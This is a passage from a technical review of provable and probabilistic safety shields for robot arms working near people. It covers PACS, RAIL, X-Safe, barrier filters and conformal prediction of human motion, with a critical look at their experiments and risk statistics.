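The policies in this section learned from human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Römer and colleagues trained them to imitate people who had steered a robot arm by remote control, added a shield much like SARA shield, and tested the combination with a person at the table. The work is still relevant to reinforcement learning because the shield checks only the motion that the network outputs, so its proof holds however the network was trained. The tests also cover learned policies, whereas the SARA shield experiments used only a preset motion.

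Römer and colleagues call their method PACS, for path-consistent safety filtering.

### Policies that plan several steps at once

A *diffusion policy* generates movements by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to demonstrated movements and a neural network learns to remove it. On the robot, the network starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement like the demonstrated ones over several rounds. Different random numbers can give different movements, so if some demonstrators passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the policy can reproduce both routes instead of averaging them into a path through the middle.

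A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs robot movements. Römer and colleagues used SmolVLA, a small model of this kind that generates movements by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion.

Both policies output an *action chunk*, a sequence of actions predicted together. On the real arm, the diffusion policy predicted 16 small changes in the joint angles, spaced 33 milliseconds apart, and SmolVLA predicted 50. The arm carried out the first six, about 0.2 seconds of motion, before the policy produced a new chunk from new images. Chunks make the motion more consistent because the arm can't switch between the left and right routes every 33 milliseconds.

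Earlier shields of this type accept only a single joint goal and plan a trajectory that comes to rest there. If such a shield received the six actions one at a time, the arm would stop after each. For a joint meant to turn at 1.5 rad/s, each action covers 0.05 radians, and all six should take 0.2 seconds. With the limits used on the real arm, 10 rad/s² for acceleration and 400 rad/s³ for jerk, a turn of 0.05 radians that starts and ends at rest takes about 0.17 seconds, so six take about one second. Giving the shield only the last of the six goals would avoid the stops, but the arm would cut across bends in the path set by the other five.

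### One trajectory for the whole chunk

PACS adds up the changes in a chunk to get a list of postures, $\hat q_{i+1}=\hat q_i+\Delta\hat q_i$, starting from the arm's present posture $\hat q_0$. A planner then looks for the fastest trajectory that passes through the first $h$ of them in order:

$$\min\ (t_h-t_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q(t_k)=\hat q_k\ \text{ for } k=0,\dots,h,\qquad t_0<t_1<\dots<t_h$$

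The trajectory must also respect the joints' limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk. Planning it takes about 5 milliseconds.

From there, PACS works like SARA shield. It checks the trajectory up to a thousand times a second and brakes along the path when a check fails. One check took 0.20 milliseconds on average. The same proof by induction applies because each chunk only supplies a new intended trajectory.

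The planner sets the timing, so the arm need not move at the demonstrators' pace. Römer and colleagues had the arm sort blocks that always started in the same positions, with nobody in the workspace. It took 21.7 seconds on average with the planner and 25.2 seconds when it received the policy's actions directly, and it succeeded in 93% of attempts in both cases. The gripper's speed on arrival hardly matters for sorting blocks, but a task that depends on speed, such as tossing an object into a bin, would probably suffer from both the new timing and any braking.

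### Why the arm should stay on its path

An imitation policy learns what to do in situations that arose in the demonstrations. Its training doesn't determine what it does in other situations, which are called *out of distribution*. Suppose all the demonstrators carried a block to the box in much the same arc, and a barrier function now pushes the gripper 15 centimetres to one side because a person is reaching across. The wrist camera now shows the table from an angle that occurs in no demonstration. The policy's next chunk may lead somewhere useless, and following it can take the arm even further from the positions in the demonstrations.

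A policy trained by reinforcement learning behind a shield can learn to recover from the shield's corrections, because they are part of its training. Demonstrators usually record their movements without a safety filter, so the data for imitation learning contains no such corrections.

Path-consistent braking avoids most of this problem because the arm stops only in postures on the policy's planned path, so only its speed is unusual. Römer and colleagues therefore left velocity out of the observations of the real-world policies, which received camera images and joint angles. If the policy also received joint speeds, an arm stopped halfway to the box would have a combination of posture and speed that never appeared in the demonstrations. Without the speeds, a stopped arm and a moving arm in the same posture give nearly the same input, so the policy continues.

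The simulated policy didn't follow this rule strictly. It received the positions of the gripper and the objects at the last two time steps, and velocity can be calculated from the change in position. Its success rate hardly fell, so leaving out velocity may matter less than argued. Perhaps the simulated arm seldom had to brake, but Römer and colleagues don't report how often it did.

Imitation-learning policies also have trouble with waiting in general. *Learning to Assist*, a 2026 study of vision-language-action models that help people, cites earlier work in which a policy without action chunks could pause indefinitely because successive observations during the pause were so similar. Action chunks solved that, but *Learning to Assist* found that the robot then moved before the person had given the cue. PACS would keep such a movement within the safety condition, but the movement could still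 spoil a handover.

### What the filter cost in simulation

In the simulated tasks, the arm had to lift a cube, put a can in a bin, or fit a square nut over a peg while a sphere moved across the table in fixed patterns. The policy learned each task from 200 demonstrations. The table gives the success rates over 100 attempts per task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
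| Original controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS trajectories, filter off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| One action at a time, stop before contact | 97% | 26% | 0% | 41% |
| One action at a time, energy limits | 94% | 33% | 4% | 44% |
| PACS, stop before contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, energy limits | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

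The filter itself did not measurably reduce performance. Chance could shift each of the PACS averages by about 4 percentage points, so 69%, 70% and 72% are effectively the same. Planning a trajectory for the whole chunk raised the average by 28 points over planning for one action at a time.

The larger loss, from 91% to 70%, occurs before the filter acts. The policy's actions were gripper movements, which the original controller followed directly. PACS controls joint angles, so a program had to convert every gripper position first. Römer and colleagues attribute the loss to small errors in this conversion, which matter most for the nut. However, the original controller also carried out eight 50-millisecond actions per chunk, whereas the general simulation settings specify two 100-millisecond actions, so the conversion may not explain the whole loss. An engineer with a policy that commands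 gripper positions should expect some loss from switching to PACS, even with no person nearby. The real policies output joint angles, so they needed no conversion.

### Sorting, handover and feeding

For the tests on a real seven-joint arm, Römer and colleagues trained each policy on 50 demonstrations per task. In *sorting*, the arm put two red blocks into a box while a person took away three green ones. The arm had to stop before any possible contact. In *handover*, it took a Lego block from a person's hand under an energy limit. In *feeding*, it moved a fork with food into a mouth and back out.

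The energy limit for feeding was 0.001 joules, which was chosen for contact with the eye. This corresponds to a speed of about 2 centimetres per second, assuming the reflected mass of 4.261 kilograms from the SARA shield tests, which used a different arm.

SmolVLA struggled with sorting and feeding, so Römer and colleagues evaluated it only on handover. There were 30 attempts (rollouts) in each condition.

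| Task and policy | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time steps in violation, filter off | Time steps in violation, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% | 0% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% | 0% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% | 0% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% | 0% |
| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% | 0% |

In total, the arm succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts without the filter and 96 of 120 with it. The 95% interval for the difference extends about 10 percentage points either way. This rules out a large drop in the success rate, but it's too wide to show that the difference in general stays within 5 points, the margin Römer and colleagues set for their own experiments.

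The feeding results come from tests on a printed face with the mouth cut out, which doesn't cough, turn away or lean toward the fork. Römer and colleagues also tried feeding a real person. They report that the arm slowed down near the face and moved the fork in and out carefully, but for this trial they don't give the number of attempts or any measurements. Their project page has videos of the tasks.

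Even with the printed face, the arm failed in 11 of 30 attempts with or without the filter, so the policy needs improvement before anyone could rely on it for meals. The energy limit also assumes that the head can move away, but someone who needs help eating may well be leaning against a headrest.

### A violation is not a collision

The unfiltered policies violated the safety condition in 56% of time steps on average, and every single attempt contained a violation. That doesn't mean that the arm hit someone in every attempt. Römer and colleagues use the word "collision" for an overlap of reachable occupancies. A time step counts as a violation when

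$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{person}}(t)\cap\mathcal{C}_{\text{robot}}(t)\neq\emptyset\quad\text{and}\quad T_{\text{robot}}(t)>T_{\text{safe}}(t)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the space that the person or the robot could occupy, and $T$ is energy. A violation therefore means that contact was possible while the arm had more energy than $T_{\text{safe}}$ allows. In sorting, $T_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, so any arm movement within the hand's possible reach is a violation. Two colleagues reaching past each other at a workbench would constantly break this rule. In feeding, the arm could violate the condition by approaching the face at 3 centimetres per second without touching it.

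Römer and colleagues don't report how often the unfiltered arm touched anyone, or how hard, so the figures can't show how many injuries the filter would prevent.

The 0% violation rate with PACS also needs caution, because the shield enforces the same condition that defines a violation. If the program works, the rate should be zero. The result confirms that the computer ran fast enough and the arm braked as planned, but it isn't an independent measurement of safety, as a reading from a force sensor on the hand would be. If the tracking system had misjudged the hand's position, the count could still have been zero, assuming violations were counted from the same tracked positions. Römer and colleagues don't describe how they tracked the hand. Also, 30 attempts without a violation aren't enough on their own to rule out rare violations.

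The PACS paper also concludes that diffusion policies can't learn safe behaviour near moving objects from demonstrations alone, but its experiment shows only that ordinary demonstrations don't teach the strict condition. The demonstrators recorded their movements without a safety filter, so they probably broke the same condition, and a policy that copied them perfectly would break it too. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy could learn the condition from demonstrations that met it.

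### How fair was the comparison with barrier functions?

Römer and colleagues also ran the sorting task with a control barrier function, which corrects the arm's commands to keep it clear of the person. The arm succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 80% under PACS. With 30 attempts each, the 95% interval for the difference is about 14 to 59 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The recorded paths show that the barrier function often pushed the gripper out of the region that the demonstrations covered, and the arm either failed or needed a few seconds to recover, which supports the argument about distribution.

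But Römer and colleagues chose and set up the competing method themselves. It is based on a filter that another group published in 2022 for robots that prepare food, and Römer and colleagues don't state how much distance it required or how strongly it reacted. These settings greatly affect how the arm moves. In the earlier example of a hand approaching from 20 centimetres away, the arm had to retreat at 0.8 metres per second with $\alpha(h)=2h$. With $\alpha(h)=20h$, it could keep advancing at up to 1 metre per second but would have to brake harder later. A different setting might have disturbed the policy less.

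The two filters probably also didn't enforce quite the same rule. An arm under PACS satisfies the rule once it stands still, but a barrier function on distance makes the arm back away from an approaching hand, which takes the policy off its path.

The 4% in simulation is suspiciously low. Every other method lifted the cube in at least 92% of attempts, while the barrier filter lifted it in only 11%. The sphere moved across the table where the objects stood, so a large safety distance could have kept the gripper away from the objects much of the time.

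*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) builds a barrier function that covers the whole arm and any object it is holding. The method maps occupied space with depth sensors, then solves Poisson's equation over the free space to get a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive elsewhere. In 1,600 simulated episodes among obstacles, the share without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the success rate also rose. In one continuous trial, a real arm completed two pick-and-place tasks while a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace.

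In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a real arm put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path every time. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, over 20 attempts per condition. Two of the PACS researchers also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

The next table compares success rates with and without a barrier filter. An attempt counts as a success if the arm completed the task, even if it hit something on the way.

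| Test | No filter | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, simulation | 70% | 4% |
| Römer and colleagues, real sorting | 77% | 43% |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge, GR00T | 35% | 40% |
| Huang and colleagues, drawer, GR00T | 70% | 40% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, their own filter | 49% | 56% |
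| Wilkinson and colleagues, an older filter | 49% | 68% |

The older filter, VLSA, protects only the gripper and had more collisions than the new one. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the gains to the filters preventing collisions, which often ruined attempts. In the PACS simulation, the unfiltered arm succeeded 70% of the time despite the sphere, so a filter had less room to improve success. Even in Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0% in the group of tasks with varied target objects, partly because the filter pushed the arm off its path.

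The harm that Römer and colleagues describe is real, but its size depends on the filter, the policy and the task. The sorting result is believable as a comparison with one barrier filter. The 68-point advantage in simulation may not be typical of comparisons with barrier functions.

Barrier filters must also distinguish the object the arm is allowed to touch from obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues remove this target from the map of obstacles, and *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies it from the model's attention weights, which show which parts of the image the model relies on. In a handover, the target is in the person's hand, which the filter should avoid. Römer and colleagues considered barrier functions less suited to such tasks and compared the two methods only on sorting.

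### When the obstacle stays where it is

PACS brakes the robot but can't steer it around an obstacle. If someone rests an arm across the planned path, the robot stops and may wait indefinitely for the person to move. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving objects and leave fixed or nearly fixed obstacles to later work. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, π0.5 and GR00T, when trained on ordinary demonstrations, hit the obstacle in every attempt without a safety filter. PACS would presumably have stopped the arm in front of the obstacle nearly every time.

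Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, had already built a reachability-based shield for policies learned by imitation, but only for static obstacles. The shield checks the space the arm would sweep through during the next 8 or 16 actions. An optimiser then looks for a safe stopping manoeuvre that could follow them. If either step fails, the arm uses the stopping manoeuvre from the previous round. The safety argument is by induction, as in PACS, but the stopping manoeuvre doesn't have to stay on the policy's path.

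Jung and colleagues tested two policies that predict chunks of actions, a diffusion policy and ACT, on a simulated task. The arm had to pick a can out of clutter and put it in a bin.

| Policy | Success, no filter | Success without a violation, no filter | Success without a violation, RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

Some of the successes without the filter came from pushing the clutter aside, which RAIL forbids. RAIL prevented more failures than it caused for the diffusion policy, but caused more than it prevented for ACT. It helped more when the arm executed fewer actions before starting a new chunk. Across eight trained versions of the diffusion policy, RAIL raised violation-free success by an average of 9.25 points with 8 actions at a time, but by only 2.25 points with 16.

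The diffusion policy's attempts took almost twice as long with RAIL. In one attempt, the arm waited at a narrow gap while the policy produced one unsafe plan after another, until it produced one that RAIL could verify. PACS might occasionally benefit from the policy's randomness too, since the policy keeps producing new chunks while the arm stands still.

Jung and colleagues also had a real arm move an object among wine glasses. They report that it did so safely but give no success rate. Each planning cycle took 0.42 seconds. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 67 centimetres in that time, so RAIL would need much faster checks to protect a person. It would also need a model of human movement.

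Huang and colleagues used the same barrier filter but changed the demonstrations. They kept 50 ordinary demonstrations and added 150 in which the arm completed the task along different routes, such as curved ones or ones shifted left or right. Collision-free success rose from 5–40% to 65–75%. When the added demonstrations showed the arm avoiding an actual obstacle in several ways, success reached 75–90%.

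Their theoretical argument measures how far the training data are from the states the arm visits under the filter. Let $p_0$ describe the states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ those in the varied ones, and $p_{\mathbb{S}}$ those that occur with the filter running. If a share $\beta$ of the data is varied, the distance of the mixture $p_{\text{mix}}$ obeys

$$D(p_{\text{mix}},p_{\mathbb{S}})\le(1-\beta)\,D(p_0,p_{\mathbb{S}})+\beta\,D(p_\nu,p_{\mathbb{S}})$$

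where $D(p,q)=\int|p(s)-q(s)|\,ds$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for entirely separate ones. With invented distances of 1.6 for the ordinary data and 1.0 for the varied data, and with $\beta=0.75$ as in the experiment, the mixture is at most 1.15 away. The inequality holds, but a smaller distance doesn't guarantee more success, and Huang and colleagues didn't measure the distances. The experiments are the better evidence.

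Training on varied demonstrations can't replace the filter. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided a collision in 80% of attempts after training on varied routes and in 65% after training on avoidance manoeuvres. Nobody stood near the arm in these tests, and the filter protected only the gripper, so the tests don't show that the arm could move safely around a person. The results suggest that PACS's advantage would shrink if the policy had learned more than one way to do its task.

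### Policies refined by reinforcement learning

Developers now often train a policy on demonstrations and then improve it with reinforcement learning. According to *VLA-Stem* (2026), recent methods of this kind for vision-language-action models mainly optimise task completion, and safety is not a central objective. *PAC-ACT* (2026) uses a reward to make a policy that predicts actions in chunks gentler in contact, and keeps the policy close to the behaviour it learned from demonstrations. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model inside a learned simulation of the world, where it also has to learn from images what counts as unsafe. Rewards and learned safety signals can reduce collisions, but they don't guarantee safety.

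PACS could run underneath any of these policies, and its proof would still hold. But Römer and colleagues didn't test one, so their success rates may not carry over. Reinforcement learning takes a policy into states no demonstrator visited, so the policy may learn faster or more direct routes that make the shield brake more often. If the shield runs during training, though, the policy can learn from being stopped. It could also learn to recover from the detours a barrier function causes, which would weaken the main reason for staying on the path.

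## Probabilistic guarantees: X-Safe and calibrated prediction of human motion

At 2 metres per second, the worst-case ball around a person's hand grows in 0.4 seconds to a radius of 0.8 metres, about the reach of a small robot arm. People rarely move that far in so short a time. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* compared motion predictors and found that assuming the person stops moving gave an average error of 8.8 centimetres per joint over the same 0.4 seconds. Because the arm must allow for the worst case, it stops more than people's usual movements require. In the SARA shield tests, an arm that had to stop before any possible contact covered only 59% of its path.

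A designer who accepts a small, stated chance of error can use smaller regions. The designer then has to establish that chance from samples, so it helps to know how strong a guarantee a set of samples can support.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a robot fails each trial with an unknown probability, and the trials are independent. If that probability were $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A clean run therefore rules out failure rates of $\varepsilon$ or more with confidence $1-\beta$ if

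$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le\beta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon\ \ge\ 1-\beta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\beta)$ is about 3, so the limit is roughly $3/n$. The 95% limits quoted earlier for runs without a collision come from this formula. In the PACS trials, each condition had 30 attempts without a violation, so the true failure rate could be as high as $1-0.05^{1/30}$, or about 9.5%. A single failure would have raised the limit to 14.9%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts requires about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million requires about three million.

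Thirty attempts with one person who already knows how the arm moves are also worth less than 30 attempts with 30 strangers.

### Finding a safe region by sampling

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) runs trials before every small movement of the arm, using a physics simulator to check one posture for collisions in each trial.

A posture of a seven-joint arm is a point with seven coordinates, one for each joint angle. Obstacles have complicated shapes in this seven-dimensional space, and there is usually no workable formula for them, but a simulator can quickly check any single posture. X-Safe looks for a region around the current posture in which almost all postures pass:

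1. It starts with a box that contains every posture the arm could reach in one action. In the simulated tests, each joint could turn by up to 0.015 radians, a little less than one degree.
2. It draws 1,024 random postures from the box, adds 28 more around the current posture and the one that the policy wants, and checks them all.
3. If few enough of them collide, it accepts the region.
4. Otherwise it searches along the line from the current posture to a colliding one for the last free point, and cuts off everything beyond that point with a flat face. It then draws new samples from what remains, for up to 12 rounds.

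The result is a polytope $\mathcal{P}$, a region with flat faces. If it has passed the test, then

$$\mathbb{P}\left[\frac{\text{volume of the colliding part of }\mathcal{P}}{\text{volume of }\mathcal{P}}>\varepsilon\right]\le\delta$$

with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\delta=0.005$ in the experiments. Testing again and again would give a bad region more chances to pass by luck. Round $k$ may therefore use only $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the permitted error, and these shares never add up to more than $\delta$.

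X-Safe then restricts the policy to the region by action masking. In the earlier example, where a shield could verify an advance of up to 4 centimetres and a retreat of up to 10, the older mask limited the arm to 4 centimetres both ways. X-Safe scales each direction separately:

$$a^{\text{safe}}=\frac{\lVert q_{\mathcal{P}}-q\rVert}{\lVert q_{\mathcal{A}}-q\rVert}\,a$$

Here $q$ is the current posture, and a line from $q$ in the direction of the action leaves the safe region at $q_{\mathcal{P}}$ and the full box at $q_{\mathcal{A}}$. A requested advance of 10 centimetres is reduced to 4 centimetres, while a retreat of 10 centimetres is unchanged. An advance of 3 centimetres is reduced to 1.2 centimetres, even though the full 3 would have been safe, so the arm slows down as it nears an obstacle.

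If no region passes within 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the centre of the largest ball that fits into the last candidate region. This usually takes the arm away from obstacles, but because that region failed the test, the movement is not proven safe, unlike the braking plans of the earlier shields.

### How far the sampling proof reaches

The theorem bounds the unsafe share of the region, not the chance that the policy's next action is unsafe. Beaudin and colleagues equate the two by assuming that the policy picks its actions uniformly from the region. But a real policy moves the arm toward its target, and the unsafe part may lie in that direction. Volume is also a strange measure in seven dimensions, because nearly all of it lies close to the faces. The inner part of the region, reaching 57% of the way to the faces in every direction, holds only 2% of the volume. Random samples rarely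 land there, although a policy that takes short steps would stay inside it. The 28 extra samples are a sensible remedy, but the proof does not include them.

The published settings also don't quite fit the theorem, which requires at least

$$M\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,\tau^2}$$

samples. With $\tau=0.5$, the value in the experiments, that is about 2,120, roughly twice the 1,024 listed. When none of the samples collide, 1,024 are plenty, since by the zero-failure bound they limit the unsafe share to about 0.5% at the same confidence. The shortage matters when the test accepts a region in which some samples did collide.

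Over $n$ actions, the chance that at least one region falls short of its guarantee can reach $n\delta$, which is 4% for eight actions.

### Two arms, three policies and no moving people

Beaudin and colleagues ran 200 simulated episodes in which a Franka Panda arm had to pick a can out of clutter and drop it into a bin. Jung and colleagues used the same task and diffusion policy to test RAIL, their reachability-based shield.

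| Safeguard | Success | Time steps in collision | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps |
| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% | 1,057 steps |

X-Safe lowered the policy's success rate by 7 percentage points, and RAIL lowered it by 20. X-Safe changed the action in 54% of time steps, compared with 22.5% for RAIL, but many of its changes only slowed the arm down. The fallback movement took over in about 4% of steps, but when Beaudin and colleagues replaced it with a plain stop, the success rate fell to 44% because the arm got stuck next to obstacles.

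Beaudin and colleagues give the share of steps in collision as 0.04% in their results table and 0.02% in the text, and describe both as well below the 2% they expected from the theorem. But 2% is a lenient standard, since it would mean an average of 21 colliding steps per episode of 1,057 steps. Even 0.04% comes to 0.4 colliding steps per episode. If each collision lasted one step, up to four in ten episodes could contain a collision; if each lasted 40 steps, about one in a hundred would. The paper doesn't report the share of episodes with a collision.

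The real-world experiment used an xArm7 and a diffusion policy that worked from camera images and was trained on 100 demonstrations. A cylinder stood in the arm's usual path, and the arm made 25 runs with X-Safe and 25 without. Without X-Safe, the arm succeeded in 13 runs and hit the obstacle in all 25. With X-Safe, it succeeded in 11 and hit nothing, but a successful run took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. The failures with X-Safe came from a loop in which the fallback pushed the arm away from the obstacle and the policy pushed it back. The difference of two successes could easily be due to chance, and 25 runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 11%. The real arm also had an extra safety margin, since it switched to the fallback whenever an action came very close to the edge of the region.

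The third policy seems to have been a person who steered the xArm7 with a 3D mouse and tried to hit things. None of the three policies was trained by reinforcement learning.

X-Safe's guarantee covers the arm itself and *quasi-static* obstacles, but not moving people. In one test, an obstacle appeared while the operator was steering, and X-Safe kept the arm away from it once the system had detected it. But every check assumes that obstacles stay still, and in a tenth of a second a hand can move 20 centimetres, far more than the arm moves in one action. Beaudin and colleagues leave people to future work. An engineer could enlarge the hand in the simulator to cover everywhere it might move in that time, but that brings back the worst-case ball unless a prediction of the hand's movement has a trustworthy margin.

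### How conformal prediction sets a margin

*Conformal prediction* uses a predictor's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. It works with any predictor, and a less accurate one gets a larger margin.

Take a program that predicts where a person's wrist will be in 0.2 seconds. An engineer runs it on $n$ recorded movements that it has not seen in training, measures the error each time and sorts the errors by size. If the margin may miss the true position with probability $\varepsilon$, then

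$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil(1-\varepsilon)(n+1)\rceil\text{-th smallest error},\qquad \mathbb{P}\big(\lVert p-\hat p\rVert\le\hat q\big)\ge1-\varepsilon$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted position and $p$ the true one. Suppose nine recordings gave errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 centimetres, and a miss probability of 20% is acceptable. Then $0.8\times10=8$, so the margin is the eighth smallest error, 9 centimetres.

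The proof works by ranking the nine old errors and the new one by size. If the new movement is no different in kind from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This condition, called *exchangeability*, means that shuffling the old and new movements doesn't change any of the probabilities. The errors can follow any distribution.

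High confidence requires a lot of data. For a miss probability of 5%, the formula gives the tenth smallest of the nine errors, which doesn't exist. That probability requires at least 19 recordings, and 0.01% requires at least 9,999. The stated probability is an average over all the sets of recordings the engineer might have collected, so with only nine recordings, the margin has about a 7% chance of covering less than 60% of future movements.

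### Smaller regions around a person

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* presents the most complete use of the method beside a robot arm. The system estimates a person's posture from two cameras. From the last two seconds of movement, a network predicts the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 seconds, along with a covariance matrix $C$ that describes how uncertain each position is. The calibration uses the error relative to this uncertainty:

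$$A=\frac{\lVert p-\hat p\rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation in the direction where the network is least certain. If the threshold is 4, a clearly visible wrist with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres gets a margin of 12 centimetres, and a half-hidden wrist with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres gets a margin of 40 centimetres. The resulting balls replace the worst-case balls in SARA shield, which here stops the arm before any contact.

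The tests used Human3.6M, a large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. The calibration aimed for a miss rate of 0.01% for each joint at each moment, and the measured rate was 0.016%. The median ball had a volume of 0.09 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than when assuming a worst-case speed of 2 metres per second. The radius shrank less, from about 55 to 28 centimetres. An arm could therefore work about half as far from the person, but the study didn't measure whether it would get more done. The margin must be much larger than the network's average error of about 7 centimetres after 0.4 seconds because it must also cover rare large errors.

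There is little data for such a strict target. The calibration movements came from half of one person's recordings, and the test movements came from one other person. The study also removed all test movements faster than 2 metres per second to match the industrial speed assumption, though a predictor is most likely to miss sudden fast movements. A monitor for unusual inputs caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. On a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the study doesn't give the number of trials. One prediction took 66 milliseconds on a powerful computer, long enough for a hand to move 13 centimetres, and there is still no guarantee on the computing time.

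Other work on arms has used predictions with less statistical backing or for a different purpose. *Integrating Uncertainty-Aware Human Motion Prediction into Graph-Based Manipulator Motion Planning* (2024) used a network's estimate of its own uncertainty to widen the arm's safety margin while a person and a robot disassembled products together. It reports smoother and safer collaboration, but leaves a statistically rigorous treatment to later studies. *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) bounds the probability of a collision with uncertain obstacles over the whole planned movement, and a real robot arm used the method to move past a person's arms. Neither uses conformal methods to calibrate its predictions on past errors, so the 7.6-fold reduction in volume remains the clearest measured gain.

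### Risk per check, per task and per year

The miss rate of 0.016% applies to one joint at one moment. Each prediction contains 13 joints at 10 moments, or 130 balls, and a miss in any of them makes the prediction wrong. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* puts the share of wrong predictions at no more than 1.3%. SARA shield checks the arm every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour, so up to 11,700 checks an hour could use a wrong prediction.

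Most of these do no harm, because the person is not near the arm or the missed joint is on the far side of the body. The study therefore calculates the hourly rate of dangerous failures as

$$900{,}000\times\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong prediction})\times\mathbb{P}(\text{contact the shield had approved}\mid\text{wrong prediction})$$

A simulation estimated the last factor by replaying the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a moving robot. Four of these positions led to a contact that the shield had approved. The hourly rate is at most $9.5\times10^{-7}$ with 99.999% confidence, just under the one-in-a-million limit that the study takes from industrial standards.

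This figure is low almost entirely because the simulation placed the person anywhere within 10 metres of the robot, which put them in its path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone who shares a table with the arm might be in its path for the full hour, 26 times as long. If the risk grows in proportion, it rises to about $2.5\times10^{-5}$ per hour, and the chance of a dangerous failure over a 2,000-hour working year rises from 0.19% to about 4.8%. The 265 billion placements also reuse the same 436 failed predictions, all from one person, so the very high confidence is weak evidence of how other people move.

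The same arithmetic applies to any per-step guarantee. If each check independently has probability $p$ of a dangerous event, the chance of at least one such event in $N$ checks is $1-(1-p)^N$. A 20-second task contains 5,000 checks, and a year of 250 eight-hour shifts contains 360,000 tasks, or 1.8 billion checks.

| Chance per check | Chance per task | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | practically certain |
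| 1 in a million | 0.5% | practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0005% | 83% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000005% | 0.18% |

Real checks are not independent. Two checks 4 milliseconds apart cover almost the same movement, so failures cluster, and the yearly chance of at least one failure is lower than in the table. The product $Np$ remains an upper limit on that chance however strongly the checks depend on each other.

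To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the chance per task must stay below about 1 in 36 million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 108 million tasks without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound, or 300 years of work by one arm. Tests alone can't establish this for a new robot, so part of the argument must rest on a proof or on assumptions about how people behave.

### When the robot changes how people move

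Conformal prediction assumes that future movements resemble the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses the method to detect failures in a two-armed robot, acknowledges that this assumption is not strictly true in practice. Robot data are correlated over time, operators change their habits, hardware wears, and sensors drift.

A robot that keeps learning can also change how the people around it move. Suppose engineers record people reaching calmly past a slow arm. After further training, the arm takes a quicker route close to someone's elbow, and the person jerks back, a movement that does not appear in the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift* and shows that it can happen without any learning. The designers first collect data with a controller that keeps no extra margin,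 then add the calibrated margin, and the people or machines around the robot react to its new behaviour.

The possible damage is easy to bound. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{new}}(\text{miss})\le\mathbb{P}_{\text{old}}(\text{miss})+\mathrm{TV}$$

If the old miss rate was 5% and $\mathrm{TV}$ is 1%, the new rate is at most 6%, which may be tolerable. If the old rate was 0.01%, the same shift can raise it to 1.01%, about a hundred times the old rate. A smaller change in behaviour can therefore break a stricter guarantee, which is a problem for robots working near people because they need strict guarantees.

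Reinforcement learning could raise the predictor's miss rate even if people behaved as before, because the policy influences which situations occur. For example, a predictor might miss 10% of the time when a person leans over the table and never otherwise. If people lean over in 1% of the recordings, the average miss rate is 0.1%. But if the predicted balls are too small in this situation, the shield lets the arm through more often, so the arm finishes sooner and the policy collects more reward. If training increases the share of such moments to 30% of the arm's working time, the miss rate rises to 3%. Worst-case reachable sets avoid this problem because they don't depend on how often each situation occurs.

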